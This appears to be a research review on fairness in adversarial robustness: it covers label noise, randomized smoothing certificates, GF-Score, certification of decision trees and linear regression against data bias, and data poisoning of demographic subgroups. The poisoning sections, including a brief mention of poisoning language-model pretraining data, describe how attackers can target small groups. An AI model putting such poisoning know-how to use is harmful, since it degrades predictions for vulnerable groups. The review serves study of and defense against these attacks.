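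Some classes also contain more hard images than others. When Lee and colleagues removed the hardest 10% of all images, robust accuracy with TRADES rose from 54.1% to 54.6%. When they removed the hardest 10% of each class, which kept the classes equal in size, it rose only to 54.2%. These differences are small, but they suggest that keeping classes equal in size can conflict with maximizing average robust accuracy. Lee and colleagues did not report how removing the images affected each class, so robust accuracy may have fallen in the weaker classes even as the average rose.

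### No measurements for demographic groups

No published study appears to have measured label noise by race, sex or age and compared it with each group's robust accuracy. The closest studies change the labels by group but measure outcomes other than robust accuracy.

Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, studied training data whose label error rates differ between protected groups. They found that requiring a model to treat groups equally, without accounting for these differences, can make it less accurate and less fair. They did not test their models against adversarial attacks. *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) examines calibration, meaning how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Even with training methods designed to tolerate noise, a minority group's calibration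 was sensitive to low rates of label error, while the majority's stayed stable until about 25% of labels were wrong. The groups in that experiment were artificial, made by altering some CIFAR-10 images.

Two other studies use census data on real demographic groups but do not alter the inputs. *Multigroup Robustness* (2024) reports that changing the labels of one race-and-sex group can bias a logistic regression model's predictions for others, so label noise in other groups may also affect a group's predictions. *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem* (2023) compares, across race and sex, how much unreliable training data could change predictions.

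*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) comes closer to the needed experiment. It adds wrong labels to minority subgroups, at rates of up to 60%, and leaves the other groups' labels unchanged, but it measures worst-group accuracy without an attack. Attacking models trained this way would show whether a noisier group is easier to fool, if the researchers also varied whether the wrong labels fell on the group's typical or unusual members.

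## Randomized smoothing: why certificates differ between groups

A smoothed classifier runs a base network on noisy copies of an input and returns the most common prediction, so its decision boundaries differ from the base network's. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021) proved in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* that smoothing shrinks the decision regions of some classes, which enlarges others. Certificates can therefore differ between groups partly because of smoothing itself. Most of the evidence again comes from comparing output classes, and all of it concerns changes to inputs, not to training data.

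### How noise shrinks a region

Suppose that inputs lie on a line and that a perfect classifier assigns everything between −1 and 1 to class A and everything else to class B. For an input at position x, the share of noisy copies that land in class A's interval is

p(x) = Φ((1 − x) / σ) − Φ((−1 − x) / σ)

With σ = 1, 68% of the votes for an input at 0 go to A. For an input at 0.95, just inside the interval, A gets 49%, because 48% of the noisy copies land beyond the near end and almost 3% beyond the far end. The smoothed classifier therefore assigns this input to B. If class A's region had no far end, the smoothed classifier's boundary would stay at 1.

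The table shows how the region changes with the noise level, assuming class A's inputs are spread evenly across the interval. The last two columns compare two inputs that are each one unit from the original boundary.

| Noise level σ | Class A's region after smoothing | Class A's accuracy | Certified radius at 0 (class A) | Certified radius at 2 (class B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.00 to 1.00 | 100% | 0.85 | 1.00 |
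| 1 | −0.93 to 0.93 | 93% | 0.48 | 1.01 |
| 1.25 | −0.74 to 0.74 | 74% | 0.24 | 1.04 |
| 1.4 | −0.48 to 0.48 | 48% | 0.09 | 1.07 |
| 1.5 | none | 0% | none | 1.11 |

Class B keeps 100% accuracy as σ increases, because its region only grows. Once σ exceeds 1.48, the smoothed classifier assigns even the center of class A's interval to class B.

Extra dimensions make the problem worse. In d dimensions, a noisy copy typically lies about σ × √d from the original, so even a little noise in each number carries most copies out of a small region. If class A fills a ball of radius 1 and has one competitor, its region vanishes at σ = 0.65 in three dimensions and at σ = 0.14 in fifty. Mohapatra and colleagues proved that with c classes, any region that fits in a ball of radius R has vanished by the time σ reaches

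R × √c / √d

A certificate normally requires more than half the votes, so the limit for certification is the one for c = 2, regardless of the number of classes. CIFAR-10 photographs, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1, all fit in a ball of radius 27.7. If a class's region lay within that ball, no image could be certified as that class once σ exceeded 0.71. But networks trained with noise still certify many images at σ = 1, so their class regions must extend well beyond the range of real photographs.

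Regions that are open on one side also shrink if they are narrow enough. Mohapatra and colleagues studied cones and found that smoothing moves the tip inward by a distance proportional to σ. With two classes, this happens to every cone narrower than half the space, and only a flat boundary stays where it was.

### Smoothing at prediction time and noise in training

Developers usually add noise to the training images as well, so that the network learns to classify noisy copies. To separate the effect of smoothing from that of training with noise, Mohapatra and colleagues first smoothed a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise, then networks trained with the same level of noise. The table gives accuracy on unaltered images for the weakest, median and strongest classes.

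| Noise level σ | Weakest, no noise in training | Median, no noise in training | Strongest, no noise in training | Weakest, noise in training | Strongest, noise in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 91% | 96% | | |
| 0.12 | 0% | 15% | 100% | 67% | 94% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 0% | 72% | 55% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 98% | 46% | 84% |
| 1 | | | | 22% | 73% |

When the network was trained without noise and smoothed at σ = 0.5, its accuracy was 0% on eight of the ten classes and 98% on one. It evidently assigned nearly all noisy images to the same class. This fits the theory, since such a network has assigned most of the space around the photographs to one class. But the lack of noisy images in training could explain the result equally well, and the experiment cannot separate that effect from the effect of a class's geometry.

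Training with noise removed much of the inequality, but the gap between the weakest and strongest classes still grew from 27 percentage points at σ = 0.12 to 51 at σ = 1. Accuracy on cats fell from 67% to 22% between the same two noise levels.

Mohapatra and colleagues argue that training with noise enlarges the regions of compact classes, which offsets some of the shrinkage but can overcompensate. In an example adapted from theirs, two classes of equal size lie on a line. The first class is entirely at 0, and the second has 90% of its examples at −1 and 10% at 10. If the best classifier for noisy training data is smoothed at the same noise level, both classes have 100% accuracy at σ = 1. At σ = 2.5, the noisy copies from 0 and −1 overlap almost completely. The smoothed classifier then assigns both points to the first class, because all of that class's examples are nearby but only 90% of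 the second class's are, and the second class's accuracy falls to 10%.

Adding more noisy copies of each training image had mixed results. With 10 copies instead of one, the weakest class's accuracy at σ = 0.25 rose from 55% to 68%. With 50 copies it was 48%, and at σ = 0.5 it fell to zero.

Averaging certified radii over only the correctly classified images can hide these losses. As the noise level σ increased from 0.12 to 3, this average rose from 0.34 to 1.80. When misclassified images were counted as zero, the average peaked at 0.51 and then fell to 0.32. At σ = 3, the weakest class had about 1% accuracy, so almost none of its images were included in the first average.

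Xu and colleagues also certified a smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier against L2 changes of up to 0.5. Certified error was high for cats and dogs and low for automobiles and ships, as it was under adversarial training on the same equally sized classes. Cats and dogs also had high error on unaltered images, so part of the certified gap is a gap in ordinary accuracy. Neither study measured the shape of each class's region in a real network, so the high certified error for cats could come from a small or narrow region, from their similarity to dogs, or from both.

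### A penalty aimed at the weakest class

Jin, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, derived what they describe as the first bound on the worst class's error for a smoothed classifier. They begin with a confusion matrix, a table whose entry in row i and column j is the share of class j that the classifier labels as class i. They set the entries for correct answers to zero, so each column adds up to the error rate of one class. With high probability, the bound is

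worst class's error on new data ≤ μ × λ + E

where λ is a single number that summarizes the confusion matrix on the training data, counting near misses as errors. E grows with the size of the network and its weights, and shrinks as the smallest class gains training examples. Group size therefore enters the theory, but only as a limit on how far performance on new data can fall short of performance on the training data. The bound also covers ordinary errors of the smoothed classifier, not its certified radii.

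Jin and colleagues call λ the largest eigenvalue, but their procedure computes the largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The difference matters when the classifier mistakes one class for another much more often than the reverse. Suppose it labels 30% of cats as dogs and 20% of dogs as cats, and makes no other mistakes. The largest singular value is 0.30, the same as the worst class's error, while the largest eigenvalue is 0.24. If the classifier stopped mistaking dogs for cats, the eigenvalue would fall to zero even though it would still mislabel 30% of cats.

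The factor μ is needed because λ can be much smaller than the worst error. If the mistakes on cats were spread evenly over nine other classes, and there were no other mistakes, λ would be 0.10 and μ would have to be 3. In simulations with random confusion matrices, μ was close to 1. However, random matrices tend to give all classes similar error rates, so these simulations provide little evidence about a classifier with one weak class.

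During training, the method calculates how much each entry of the matrix contributes to λ and adds a proportional penalty for the corresponding mistakes. In the cat and dog example, the entire penalty falls on cats mistaken for dogs.

Jin and colleagues fine-tuned smoothed CIFAR-10 networks with this penalty and with FRL, CFA, WAT and FAAL, four methods designed to make robustness more equal between classes in adversarial training. The table shows certified accuracy at two radii with σ = 0.25.

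| Fine-tuning | Overall, radius 0.25 | Weakest class, radius 0.25 | Overall, radius 0.5 | Weakest class, radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0% | 32% | 42.8% | 20% |
| FRL | 59.4% | 34% | 42.4% | 20% |
| CFA | 60.6% | 32% | 43.2% | 22% |
| WAT | 59.2% | 34% | 42.0% | 24% |
| FAAL | 60.2% | 36% | 43.0% | 22% |
| Penalty on λ | 60.0% | 42% | 43.8% | 24% |

The 10-point gain at radius 0.25 is among the largest in the study. However, the test used only 50 images per class, so that gain amounts to five images, and the 2-point lead over FAAL at radius 0.5 amounts to one. The weakest class also improved at other noise levels, usually by 4 to 8 points, with little change in overall accuracy. This consistency makes a real benefit likely, although the comparisons reuse the same test images.

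On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the penalty raised the weakest class's certified accuracy at radius 0.05 from 12% to 18%. Jin and colleagues identified the weakest class before fine-tuning and tested the same class afterwards. Another class could have become the weakest, so the gain in the lowest class accuracy may be smaller.

### GF-Score and what its certificate covers

GF-Score, which Shah and colleagues used to compare the classes in robust CIFAR-10 models, does not add noise to images. It builds on a measure that Li, Chen and Ho (2023) introduced in *GREAT Score*. For an image whose correct class is y, the score is

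g = √(π/2) × max(p_y − highest probability of any other class, 0)

where the probabilities are the model's own outputs for that image. The score is zero for a misclassified image and at most 1.25 for a correct one. Li and colleagues averaged it over images from a generative model, and Shah and colleagues averaged it within each class. They then compared the class averages in four ways:

- The disparity index is the highest class average minus the lowest.
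- The Gini coefficient is the average difference between two classes, divided by twice the overall mean.
- The worst-case score is the lowest class average.
- The penalized score is the overall mean minus a multiple of the disparity index, which they set to one half.

The disparity index and the Gini coefficient lead to different conclusions about whether greater robustness comes with less equality. The CIFAR-10 model with the highest average, 0.526, had a disparity index of 0.319 and a Gini coefficient of 0.105. A model with an average of 0.105 had a smaller disparity index, 0.111, but a larger Gini coefficient, 0.194. Across the 17 models, higher averages generally came with a wider range, as Shah and colleagues found, but with smaller relative gaps.

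On ImageNet, two of the five models had a class with a score of 0.000. This mainly means that the model almost never recognized the class with any confidence, even without an attack, though Shah and colleagues describe it as zero certified robustness. ImageNet's standard test set has only 50 images per class, so the wide gap between the highest and lowest of the thousand class averages is partly due to chance.

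Both papers present g as a proved lower bound on the L2 change needed to alter the model's answer. However, the factor √(π/2) comes from a result about functions averaged over bell-curve noise, whereas g uses the model's outputs on single images. For an unsmoothed classifier, g cannot be a valid bound, because it can be increased without moving the boundary. Models commonly end with a step called softmax, which turns raw scores into probabilities. Dividing the raw scores by a small constant before softmax pushes the highest probability towards 1 without changing any answer. With a small enough constant, every correctly classified image gets a g of about 1.25, even if it lies 0.01 from the boundary.

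The published figures also depend on this kind of rescaling. Li and colleagues reported an average of 0.507 for one RobustBench model, and 1.216 after adjusting its outputs to match the results of attacks. Shah and colleagues reported 0.465 for the same model, and 0.330 after choosing the scaling that best matched the models' accuracy on unaltered images.

GF-Score therefore doesn't guarantee a safe distance for any class. It measures how much more confidence the model assigns to the correct class than to any other, which is still a useful rough indicator of robustness. After the adjustment, its ranking of the 17 models correlated with their RobustBench ranking at 0.87.

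### When a low certificate is only a loose bound

Randomized smoothing can understate the margin much more for one input than for another. In the first table, the inputs at 0 and 2 have certified radii of 0.48 and 1.01 when σ = 1. Their actual distances to the smoothed classifier's boundary are 0.93 and 1.07. The second input's certified radius is about twice the first's, but its actual distance is only about 15% larger.

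This happens because the radius depends only on the share of votes for the winning class, as *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains. The input at 0 loses votes at both ends of its interval, but an attacker can move it towards only one end at a time. The certificate is much tighter for the input at 2 because its lost votes all lie on one side.

Mohapatra and colleagues found the same pattern for cones in 25 dimensions. For a point on the axis of a cone with sides 10 degrees from the axis, the certified radius never exceeded 49% of the distance to the original boundary. For a cone with sides 80 degrees from the axis, it reached 84%. The certified radius falls short partly because smoothing moves the boundary closer to the point, and partly because the certificate underestimates the distance to the smoothed boundary.

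With more than two classes, logistic regression gives each class a region with several flat sides. Smoothing rounds off the corners of these regions and underestimates how far points near the corners are from the boundary. This could help explain why Nanda and colleagues found that smoothing often misjudged which groups were less robust in logistic regression, including on face images.

Certificates can also be looser for some classes because of a common shortcut. The full formula of Cohen and colleagues uses the vote shares of both the winner and the runner-up:

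R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_winner) − Φ⁻¹(p_runner-up))

In practice, the radius is computed by assuming that the runner-up receives all the remaining votes. Suppose σ = 0.5 and the correct class wins 60% of the votes. This shortcut gives a radius of 0.13. The full formula gives the same radius if one other class has the remaining 40%, but 0.38 if four classes have 10% each. The shortcut therefore doesn't change the radius for a cat that the network confuses only with dogs, but makes it much smaller for an image whose wrong votes are spread over several classes.

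The number of noisy copies also limits the certified radius. If every copy receives the same answer, 100,000 copies support a radius of at most 3.81σ with 99.9% confidence, while 200 support at most 1.83σ. A small sample can therefore hide differences between groups whose inputs nearly always receive the same answer on every copy. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports accuracy under attack up to 30 points above certified accuracy, and attributes the gap to a conservative bound from 200 copies. However, the two figures are not directly comparable, because accuracy under attack excludes inputs that the model misclassified before the attack, while certified accuracy counts them as failures.

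Tighter certificates require more information than the vote share. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) adds a limit on how quickly the underlying network's output can change, and better statistical estimates when there are many classes. Researchers can also attack the smoothed classifier itself. If two groups have different certificates but resist the same attacks equally well, loose certificates are a plausible explanation for the gap, although a stronger attack might still show that one group is less robust.

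### Age, label noise and small subgroups

Certified results for demographic groups are rare. Besides the work of Nanda and colleagues on face images, there is a study by Li and colleagues, which scored six commercial services that classify faces as male or female, using 500 computer-generated faces per group. Older faces scored higher than younger ones on all six, by 0.07 to 0.29. Li and colleagues checked the result on one service with an attack limited to 100 queries. Accuracy under attack was 84.4% for older faces and 72.6% for younger ones.

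These scores have the same weakness as GF-Score, so they show differences in confidence and accuracy, not in proved distances. Another classifier supplied the "correct" sex of each generated face, and its mistakes may have affected the groups differently. The age difference is the reverse of the one in the autoencoder results on CelebA, where older people were less robust, but rebuilding a face and classifying its sex are different tasks.

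None of these studies varied data density or label noise, but the geometry suggests how smoothing might interact with wrong labels. Smoothing removes small regions, including those that a network creates around mislabeled photographs. On CIFAR-10, with ten classes and σ = 0.25, any isolated region that fits in a ball of radius 4.4 disappears. Smoothing could therefore benefit a group with many wrong labels, unless training with noise had already enlarged those regions. But it would also erase an equally small region of correct answers around a few unusual members of a group, because the vote depends on the region's size and shape, not whether its label is right.

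## Attacks on the training data: which groups' predictions can be changed

An attacker who alters the training data can change a person's prediction without altering that person's record, because training the model on different data may move the decision boundary past that record. When an attacker alters an input instead, the boundary stays fixed. Whether altered training data changes the prediction depends on how far the data can move the boundary and how far the person is from it. Two groups with equal margins can therefore differ in how vulnerable they are to training-data attacks.

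Honest mistakes in the data can have the same effect as an attack. In *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees*, Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2021) therefore treated the two alike. A decision tree sorts people by a series of yes-or-no questions, then gives each person the most common label among the training examples with the same answers. The researchers tried to prove that a person's prediction would stay the same even if a limited number of training records were wrong.

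### Missing, mislabeled and fake records

They described three ways in which a dataset might differ from the one that an unbiased process would have produced:

- Missing data: up to m records are absent, so the method considers every dataset made by adding up to m records.
- Label flipping: up to l labels are wrong, so it considers every way of changing up to l labels.
- Fake data: up to k records do not belong, so it considers every way of removing up to k records.

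A user can combine these bias models or restrict them to one group, such as women with negative job evaluations. The prediction for a person is robust if training on any dataset under consideration gives the same answer. Training a tree on each dataset is impractical because there are too many of them. If up to 1% of 1,000 women may have the wrong label, there are more than 10^23 possible datasets, and with missing data the number can be infinite.

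The method instead runs the learning algorithm once, replacing each number with a range that covers its values across all the possible datasets. In the paper's example, an employer has hiring records for nine applicants who took a test. The employer rejected all four who scored 3 or less and hired four of the five who scored higher. The decision tree splits applicants by whether they scored 3 or less. The proportion hired in the higher-scoring group is 0.8, so the tree predicts that anyone who scores above 3 should be hired.

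Now suppose the employer may have wrongly rejected one Black applicant. It rejected two, with scores of 1 and 8. If it was wrong to reject the one who scored 8, the proportion on the higher branch should be 1, so the method replaces 0.8 with the range 0.8 to 1. A new Black applicant with a score of 7 falls on this branch, and the whole range is above one half, so the prediction is the same whichever dataset is correct. If any two of the nine labels could be wrong, the range would be 0.4 to 1, and the method could not certify the prediction.

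The method must also allow for the tree using a different question. For each question, it calculates a range for how mixed the labels could remain after the split, and it keeps every question that could leave them least mixed. It certifies a prediction only if every question it keeps leads to that prediction.

A failed certificate does not prove that a prediction is fragile, because the calculated ranges can be too wide. If a proportion p of a branch has one label, the branch's contribution to the split score depends on 2p(1 − p). In the hiring example, p is either 0.8 or 1, so this value is either 0.32 or 0. The interval calculation lets p and 1 − p vary separately, which gives a range of 0 to 0.4. These errors can add up until the method cannot rule out a change in the prediction that no possible dataset would cause. Certificates for altered inputs can also fail because their ranges are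 too wide.

### Certified predictions by race and sex

Meyer and colleagues tested three datasets. Adult Income contains US census records, COMPAS contains records of criminal defendants, used to predict who will reoffend, and Drug Consumption contains survey data. The table gives the share of test predictions that they certified.

| Dataset | Training records | Up to 0.4% missing | Up to 0.4% mislabeled | Up to 0.2% missing and 0.2% fake |
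|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug Consumption | 1,262 | 94.5% | 92.1% | 94.5% |
| Adult Income | 32,561 | 60.9% | 34.8% | 68.3% |
| COMPAS | 4,629 | 45.3% | 20.6% | 43.2% |

Wrong labels do more damage than missing records because correcting one takes a vote from one answer and gives it to the other. Meyer and colleagues attributed the differences between datasets to how cleanly the first question separates the labels. The labels remained most mixed in COMPAS, which scored 0.45 on a scale where 0.5 is an even mix, compared with 0.35 for Drug Consumption and 0.30 for Adult Income. This fits the low certification rates for COMPAS, but Adult Income had the cleanest split and fewer certified predictions than Drug Consumption, possibly because its tree had two levels of questions and the others had one. On COMPAS, adding a second level reduced the certified share from 71.5% to 51.5% when 0.1% of labels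 could be wrong.

COMPAS also had the largest gaps between demographic groups. The first column of figures below gives the share of each group that the method certified. The second comes from a separate test, in which the researchers retrained the tree 10,000 times, each time after randomly changing up to 3% of the labels, to see whether a prediction ever changed.

| Group in COMPAS | Certified, up to 0.4% of labels wrong | Prediction changed in random tests, up to 3% wrong |
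|---|---|---|
| White women | 50.4% | 29% |
| White men | 38.8% | 27% |
| Black women | 0% | 50% |
| Black men | 0% | 37% |

A tree with only one question makes extreme results like 0% more likely, because it gives the same prediction to everyone with the same answers to all the candidate questions.

Meyer and colleagues traced the racial gap to the training data. The same question gave the best split for every combination of race and sex, but the labels were more mixed after the split for Black people (impurity 0.46) than for white women (0.41). If both branches had the same mix of labels, these values would correspond to majorities of about 64% and 71%. In a branch of 100 people, 15 flipped labels would then overturn the majority for Black people, compared with 22 for white women. Group size cannot explain the gap, because COMPAS has more records of Black defendants than of white ones.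 However, the difference in impurity is only a partial explanation, because Meyer and colleagues calculated it for each group separately, whereas the tree pools everyone's labels.

The random tests are evidence that the gap is real rather than a result of overly wide ranges. They covered only 100 people, so each percentage in the second column is imprecise. They also left most cases unresolved. When up to 0.5% of labels could be wrong, the method certified 9.3% of predictions and random testing changed 4%, so about 87% could be either robust or fragile.

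The other datasets had smaller gaps or none. On Adult Income, the certified share was about 5 points lower for Black men than for other groups, and at higher error rates it was also about 5 points lower for white women than for white men or Black women. On Drug Consumption, the certified share was similar for men and women. The researchers did not compare races on that dataset because more than 91% of the people in it were white.

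### Whose labels might be wrong

The COMPAS gap depended on which labels the researchers assumed could be wrong. Police may arrest white people too rarely, so some white defendants who reoffended may be recorded as not having done so. When only white defendants' "did not reoffend" labels could be wrong, the gaps between groups nearly disappeared, and Black men became the most robust group.

The opposite assumption is that excessive policing of Black people has led to incorrect records of reoffending. When only those labels could be wrong, the certified share was about 50% for every group at an error rate of 0.4%. At error rates from 1.1% to at least 10.8%, it was 32.9% for white people and zero for Black people. Both assumptions describe unequal policing, but they lead to different conclusions about whose predictions are reliable. Meyer and colleagues were unsure whether the gap under the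 second assumption came from the data or from their method's imprecision.

Linear models allow exact answers. In *Certifying Data-Bias Robustness in Linear Regression*, the same researchers used the fact that a linear regression's prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels:

prediction = z₁y₁ + z₂y₂ + … + zₙyₙ

Each y is a label, and the weights z depend only on people's features, so the worst case is to change the labels with the greatest effect on the sum. If the labels are 3 and 4 and the weights are −1 and 2, the prediction is 5. If one label could be wrong by up to 1, the prediction could be anywhere from 3 to 7. The method finds these limits exactly, so a prediction that fails the test really can change.

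These exact calculations produced the earlier finding that racial gaps were large in states with few Black people in the data. A small group can be fragile because the same number of wrong labels can affect a larger share of it. In Wisconsin, only 2.6% of records were of Black people, or about 680 of the 26,153 used for training. An error rate of 1% allows 262 wrong labels, which would affect 38% of Black people if all were in their records, compared with about 1% of white people if all were in theirs.

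When only Black people's labels could be wrong, predictions for white people in Wisconsin became much more stable, but predictions for Black people barely did. In Georgia, where Black people made up a larger share of the data, predictions for both groups became more stable. *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem* found that, across five states, restricting the errors to one race or sex generally stabilized predictions for the other group more. This matches the COMPAS results, in which predictions for Black people stabilized most when only white people's labels could be wrong.

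In four of the five states, predictions for women were also less stable than those for men when any label could be wrong, sometimes by more than 20 points. Group size probably doesn't explain this gap, because the US workforce has similar numbers of men and women.

### Measuring how hard a subgroup is to poison

Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, attacked thousands of subgroups to find out why some are easier to poison. Their attacker adds invented records to the training data and succeeds if the retrained model misclassifies at least half of a chosen subgroup. They defined

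difficulty = smallest number of added records that succeeds / number of original records

so a low value means that the subgroup is vulnerable. The measured difficulty is an upper limit, because a better attack might need fewer records.

The attacker first chooses a target model that misclassifies the subgroup but otherwise fits the original data well, then adds records that move the trained model towards this target. Against one subgroup, the attack needed 87 records with a good target and 647 with a poor one, so Rose and colleagues tried many targets and kept the most efficient attack. All their models were linear support vector machines, which separate two classes with a flat boundary.

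The experiments began with 1,430 synthetic datasets, each with two features and two classes. The datasets differed in the distance between the classes and the share of random labels. Each dataset was divided into 16 clusters, and the members of one class within a cluster formed a subgroup. Even before the attack, the model misclassified some subgroups badly enough for the attack to count as successful. Excluding these left 12,317 subgroups.

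When the classes were poorly separated, nearly all subgroups were easy to poison, and the dataset as a whole mattered more than the properties of any one subgroup. In one such dataset, poisoning the hardest of the illustrated subgroups took 70 added records for 2,000 original ones, a difficulty of 3.5%. Differences between subgroups mattered much more when the classes were well separated. In one dataset of this kind, difficulty ranged from just over 5% to just under 36%.

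Rose and colleagues used Adult Income, with 15,682 training records, to test real demographic groups. They defined subgroups by up to three attributes, such as occupation, education and sex, and targeted only people with incomes of $50,000 or less. The difficulty of the attack again varied widely among the 2,736 subgroups that required one.

### Position in the data, not size or margin alone

They compared difficulty with four properties on both the synthetic and the census data. Three had no strong relation to it:

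- the subgroup's size
- the model's accuracy on the subgroup before the attack
- the model's loss on the subgroup before the attack, which reflects its members' average distance to the boundary

The fourth, called the model loss difference, correlated strongly with difficulty. It is the increase in loss on the original data when the normal model is replaced with the best available model that misclassifies the subgroup. If the increase is small, the boundary can move past the subgroup without causing many errors elsewhere, but if it is large, the move also causes errors on other correctly labeled examples, and the attacker needs more records to outweigh them.

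Two subgroups in a well-separated synthetic dataset were similar in size and about equally far from the boundary, and the model classified both perfectly before the attack. Yet the attacker needed to add only half as many records to change the predictions for one as for the other. Margin is therefore a much weaker predictor for attacks on the training data than for attacks that alter inputs, where it almost determines the result.

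However, the model loss difference comes close to restating what it is supposed to explain, as margin does for altered inputs. The attack moves the model towards one of the target models used to calculate the loss difference, so some correlation with the attack's success is built in. Measuring the loss difference also requires training a target model for each subgroup. The other three properties might still be useful in combination, but Rose and colleagues did not test this.

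Among subgroups of similar size that the model classified perfectly, those whose description also fit more high earners were easier to poison. If some female clerical workers already earn more than $50,000, the attacker has to change the model less to make it predict a high income for the rest.

Even this relation left large differences unexplained. Among female clerical workers, the subgroup with relationship status "not in family" had a difficulty of 0.07 (about 1,100 added records), while the "unmarried" subgroup had a difficulty of 0.02 (about 310), although the two were similar in size and the model classified both perfectly.

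### Neural networks and subgroup size

Unlike a flat boundary, a neural network's boundary can bend around one subgroup. In *Fragile Giants*, Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) tested whether this flexibility makes larger networks easier to poison. They changed the labels of subgroups in three datasets: Adult Income, CelebA and CivilComments (a collection of internet comments labeled as toxic or non-toxic). They then measured the drop in accuracy on the targeted subgroup.

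When two thirds of a subgroup's labels were wrong, the average drop in accuracy was 89% larger in the biggest models than in the smallest on Adult Income, 45% larger on CivilComments and 22% larger on CelebA. Model size mattered most for medium-sized subgroups. In one such subgroup, 314 non-toxic comments about Buddhists, accuracy fell by 2 points in the smallest language model and by 82 points in a larger one.

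Unlike Rose and colleagues, Gupta and colleagues found that larger subgroups tended to be more vulnerable. The average drop was 48 points for a subgroup of 314 comments and 79 points for one of 5,541. The smallest subgroups in CivilComments and CelebA were barely affected. But Gupta and colleagues changed a fixed share of each subgroup's labels, which meant about 209 labels in the subgroup of 314 and 3,694 in the subgroup of 5,541. An attacker who could change only 209 labels might well do more damage to the smaller subgroup than to the larger one.

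An attacker may need to change very few training labels to alter a person's prediction. In *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026) searched for small sets of labels that, if changed, would alter one person's prediction after retraining. On four larger datasets, including Adult Income and COMPAS, changing at most 0.1% of the labels was enough to change the prediction for 9% to 22% of the people tested. These shares are minimums because the search may have missed other changes that would work. The search succeeded even for some people far from the decision boundary. The paper does not break down the results by race or sex.

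*Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that information from a model trained on clean data can predict which individual inputs are easiest and hardest to poison. Averaging these predictions within demographic groups could allow the groups' vulnerability to be compared before an attack.

A successful attack on a small group can also be hard to notice. In *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), changing 48 truck labels to "car" made a classifier mistake 95.7% of trucks for cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks made up about 3% of the training examples, so misclassifying all of them could lower overall accuracy by at most about 3 points. *Adversarial Bias* (2025) describes an attack that adds records to make a model less fair while largely preserving its overall performance. This attack may go unnoticed unless someone monitors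 the model's performance on the targeted group.

### Missed pneumonia by sex and age

Kulkarni and colleagues also compared whole sexes and age groups in their attack on chest X-ray labels, which they repeated on three types of neural network. The table uses the same score as before, where higher means more vulnerable, and omits patients over 80 because there were too few for reliable results.

| Targeted group | Share of training images | DenseNet121 | ResNet50 | InceptionV3 |
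|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 44% | 3.91 | 3.70 | 3.46 |
| Male | 56% | 3.59 | 4.31 | 5.48 |
| Aged 0–20 | 6% | 3.85 | 3.07 | 3.37 |
| Aged 20–40 | 25% | 3.11 | 1.82 | 2.47 |
| Aged 40–60 | 44% | 0.94 | 1.49 | 1.62 |
| Aged 60–80 | 24% | 2.54 | 2.58 | 2.65 |

Female patients were more vulnerable in DenseNet121, the main model, but male patients were more vulnerable in the other two. The study therefore provides little evidence that either sex is generally easier to attack. But patients aged 20 or under were the most vulnerable age group in all three models, and those aged 40 to 60 were the least vulnerable.

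Part of the age difference comes from the score, which compares each group with an average that includes that group. Suppose an attack raises one group's missed-diagnosis rate by 50 percentage points and leaves everyone else's unchanged. Assuming the groups' shares of pneumonia patients match their shares of images, a group that makes up 6% of patients ends up 47 points further above the average, while one that makes up 44% ends up only 28 points further above it. Group size does not explain the whole difference, since patients aged 20 to 40 and 60 to 80 were about equally numerous but had different scores, and which group scored higher varied between models.

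When the researchers attacked female patients' labels, DenseNet121 also missed more female patients' pneumonia in two other X-ray collections, relative to all patients. The area under the ROC curve, a common measure that summarizes performance over all decision thresholds, could have hidden the attack. When the researchers changed 75% of female patients' pneumonia labels, this measure did not change significantly for female patients, even though their missed diagnoses rose significantly.

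### Comparison with altered inputs

Good separation between classes protects a group against both altered inputs and altered training data. It leaves room for larger margins, and it gives the correct answer a larger majority in the training data, so more wrong labels are needed to overturn it. Existing label noise makes both kinds of attack easier. It increases vulnerability to altered inputs mainly when a flexible model fits individual wrong labels. Even a rigid model becomes more vulnerable to altered training data, because the existing errors have already weakened the evidence for the correct answer.

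Overlap with other groups can make a group more or less vulnerable, depending on the attack. Older women in CelebA were vulnerable to altered inputs partly because their features resembled those of younger women. If the attacker changes labels instead, similar people from another group can protect the group, provided that their labels are correct and match the group's true labels. Gupta and colleagues could barely affect the smallest subgroups, perhaps because the models classified members of those subgroups by their similarity to other examples, whose labels were still correct.

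The role of group size depends largely on whether the attacker is limited to a share of the whole dataset or a share of the group's data. If the limit is a share of the whole dataset, the attacker can concentrate the changes on a small group, as in the Wisconsin example. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) raises a similar concern that harmful text may more easily saturate the web text available to train language models in a less widely used language, though it did not measure this. If the limit is a share of the group's data, the group's small size no longer gives the attacker this advantage.

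Rebalancing could therefore help protect a small group from an attacker who can change only a fixed number of records, if it adds new, correctly labeled people. In a branch of 100 people with a 64% majority, changing 15 labels is enough to change the prediction. If the branch is doubled with new people in the same proportions, the attacker needs to change 29. Copying the existing records would also copy any wrong labels.
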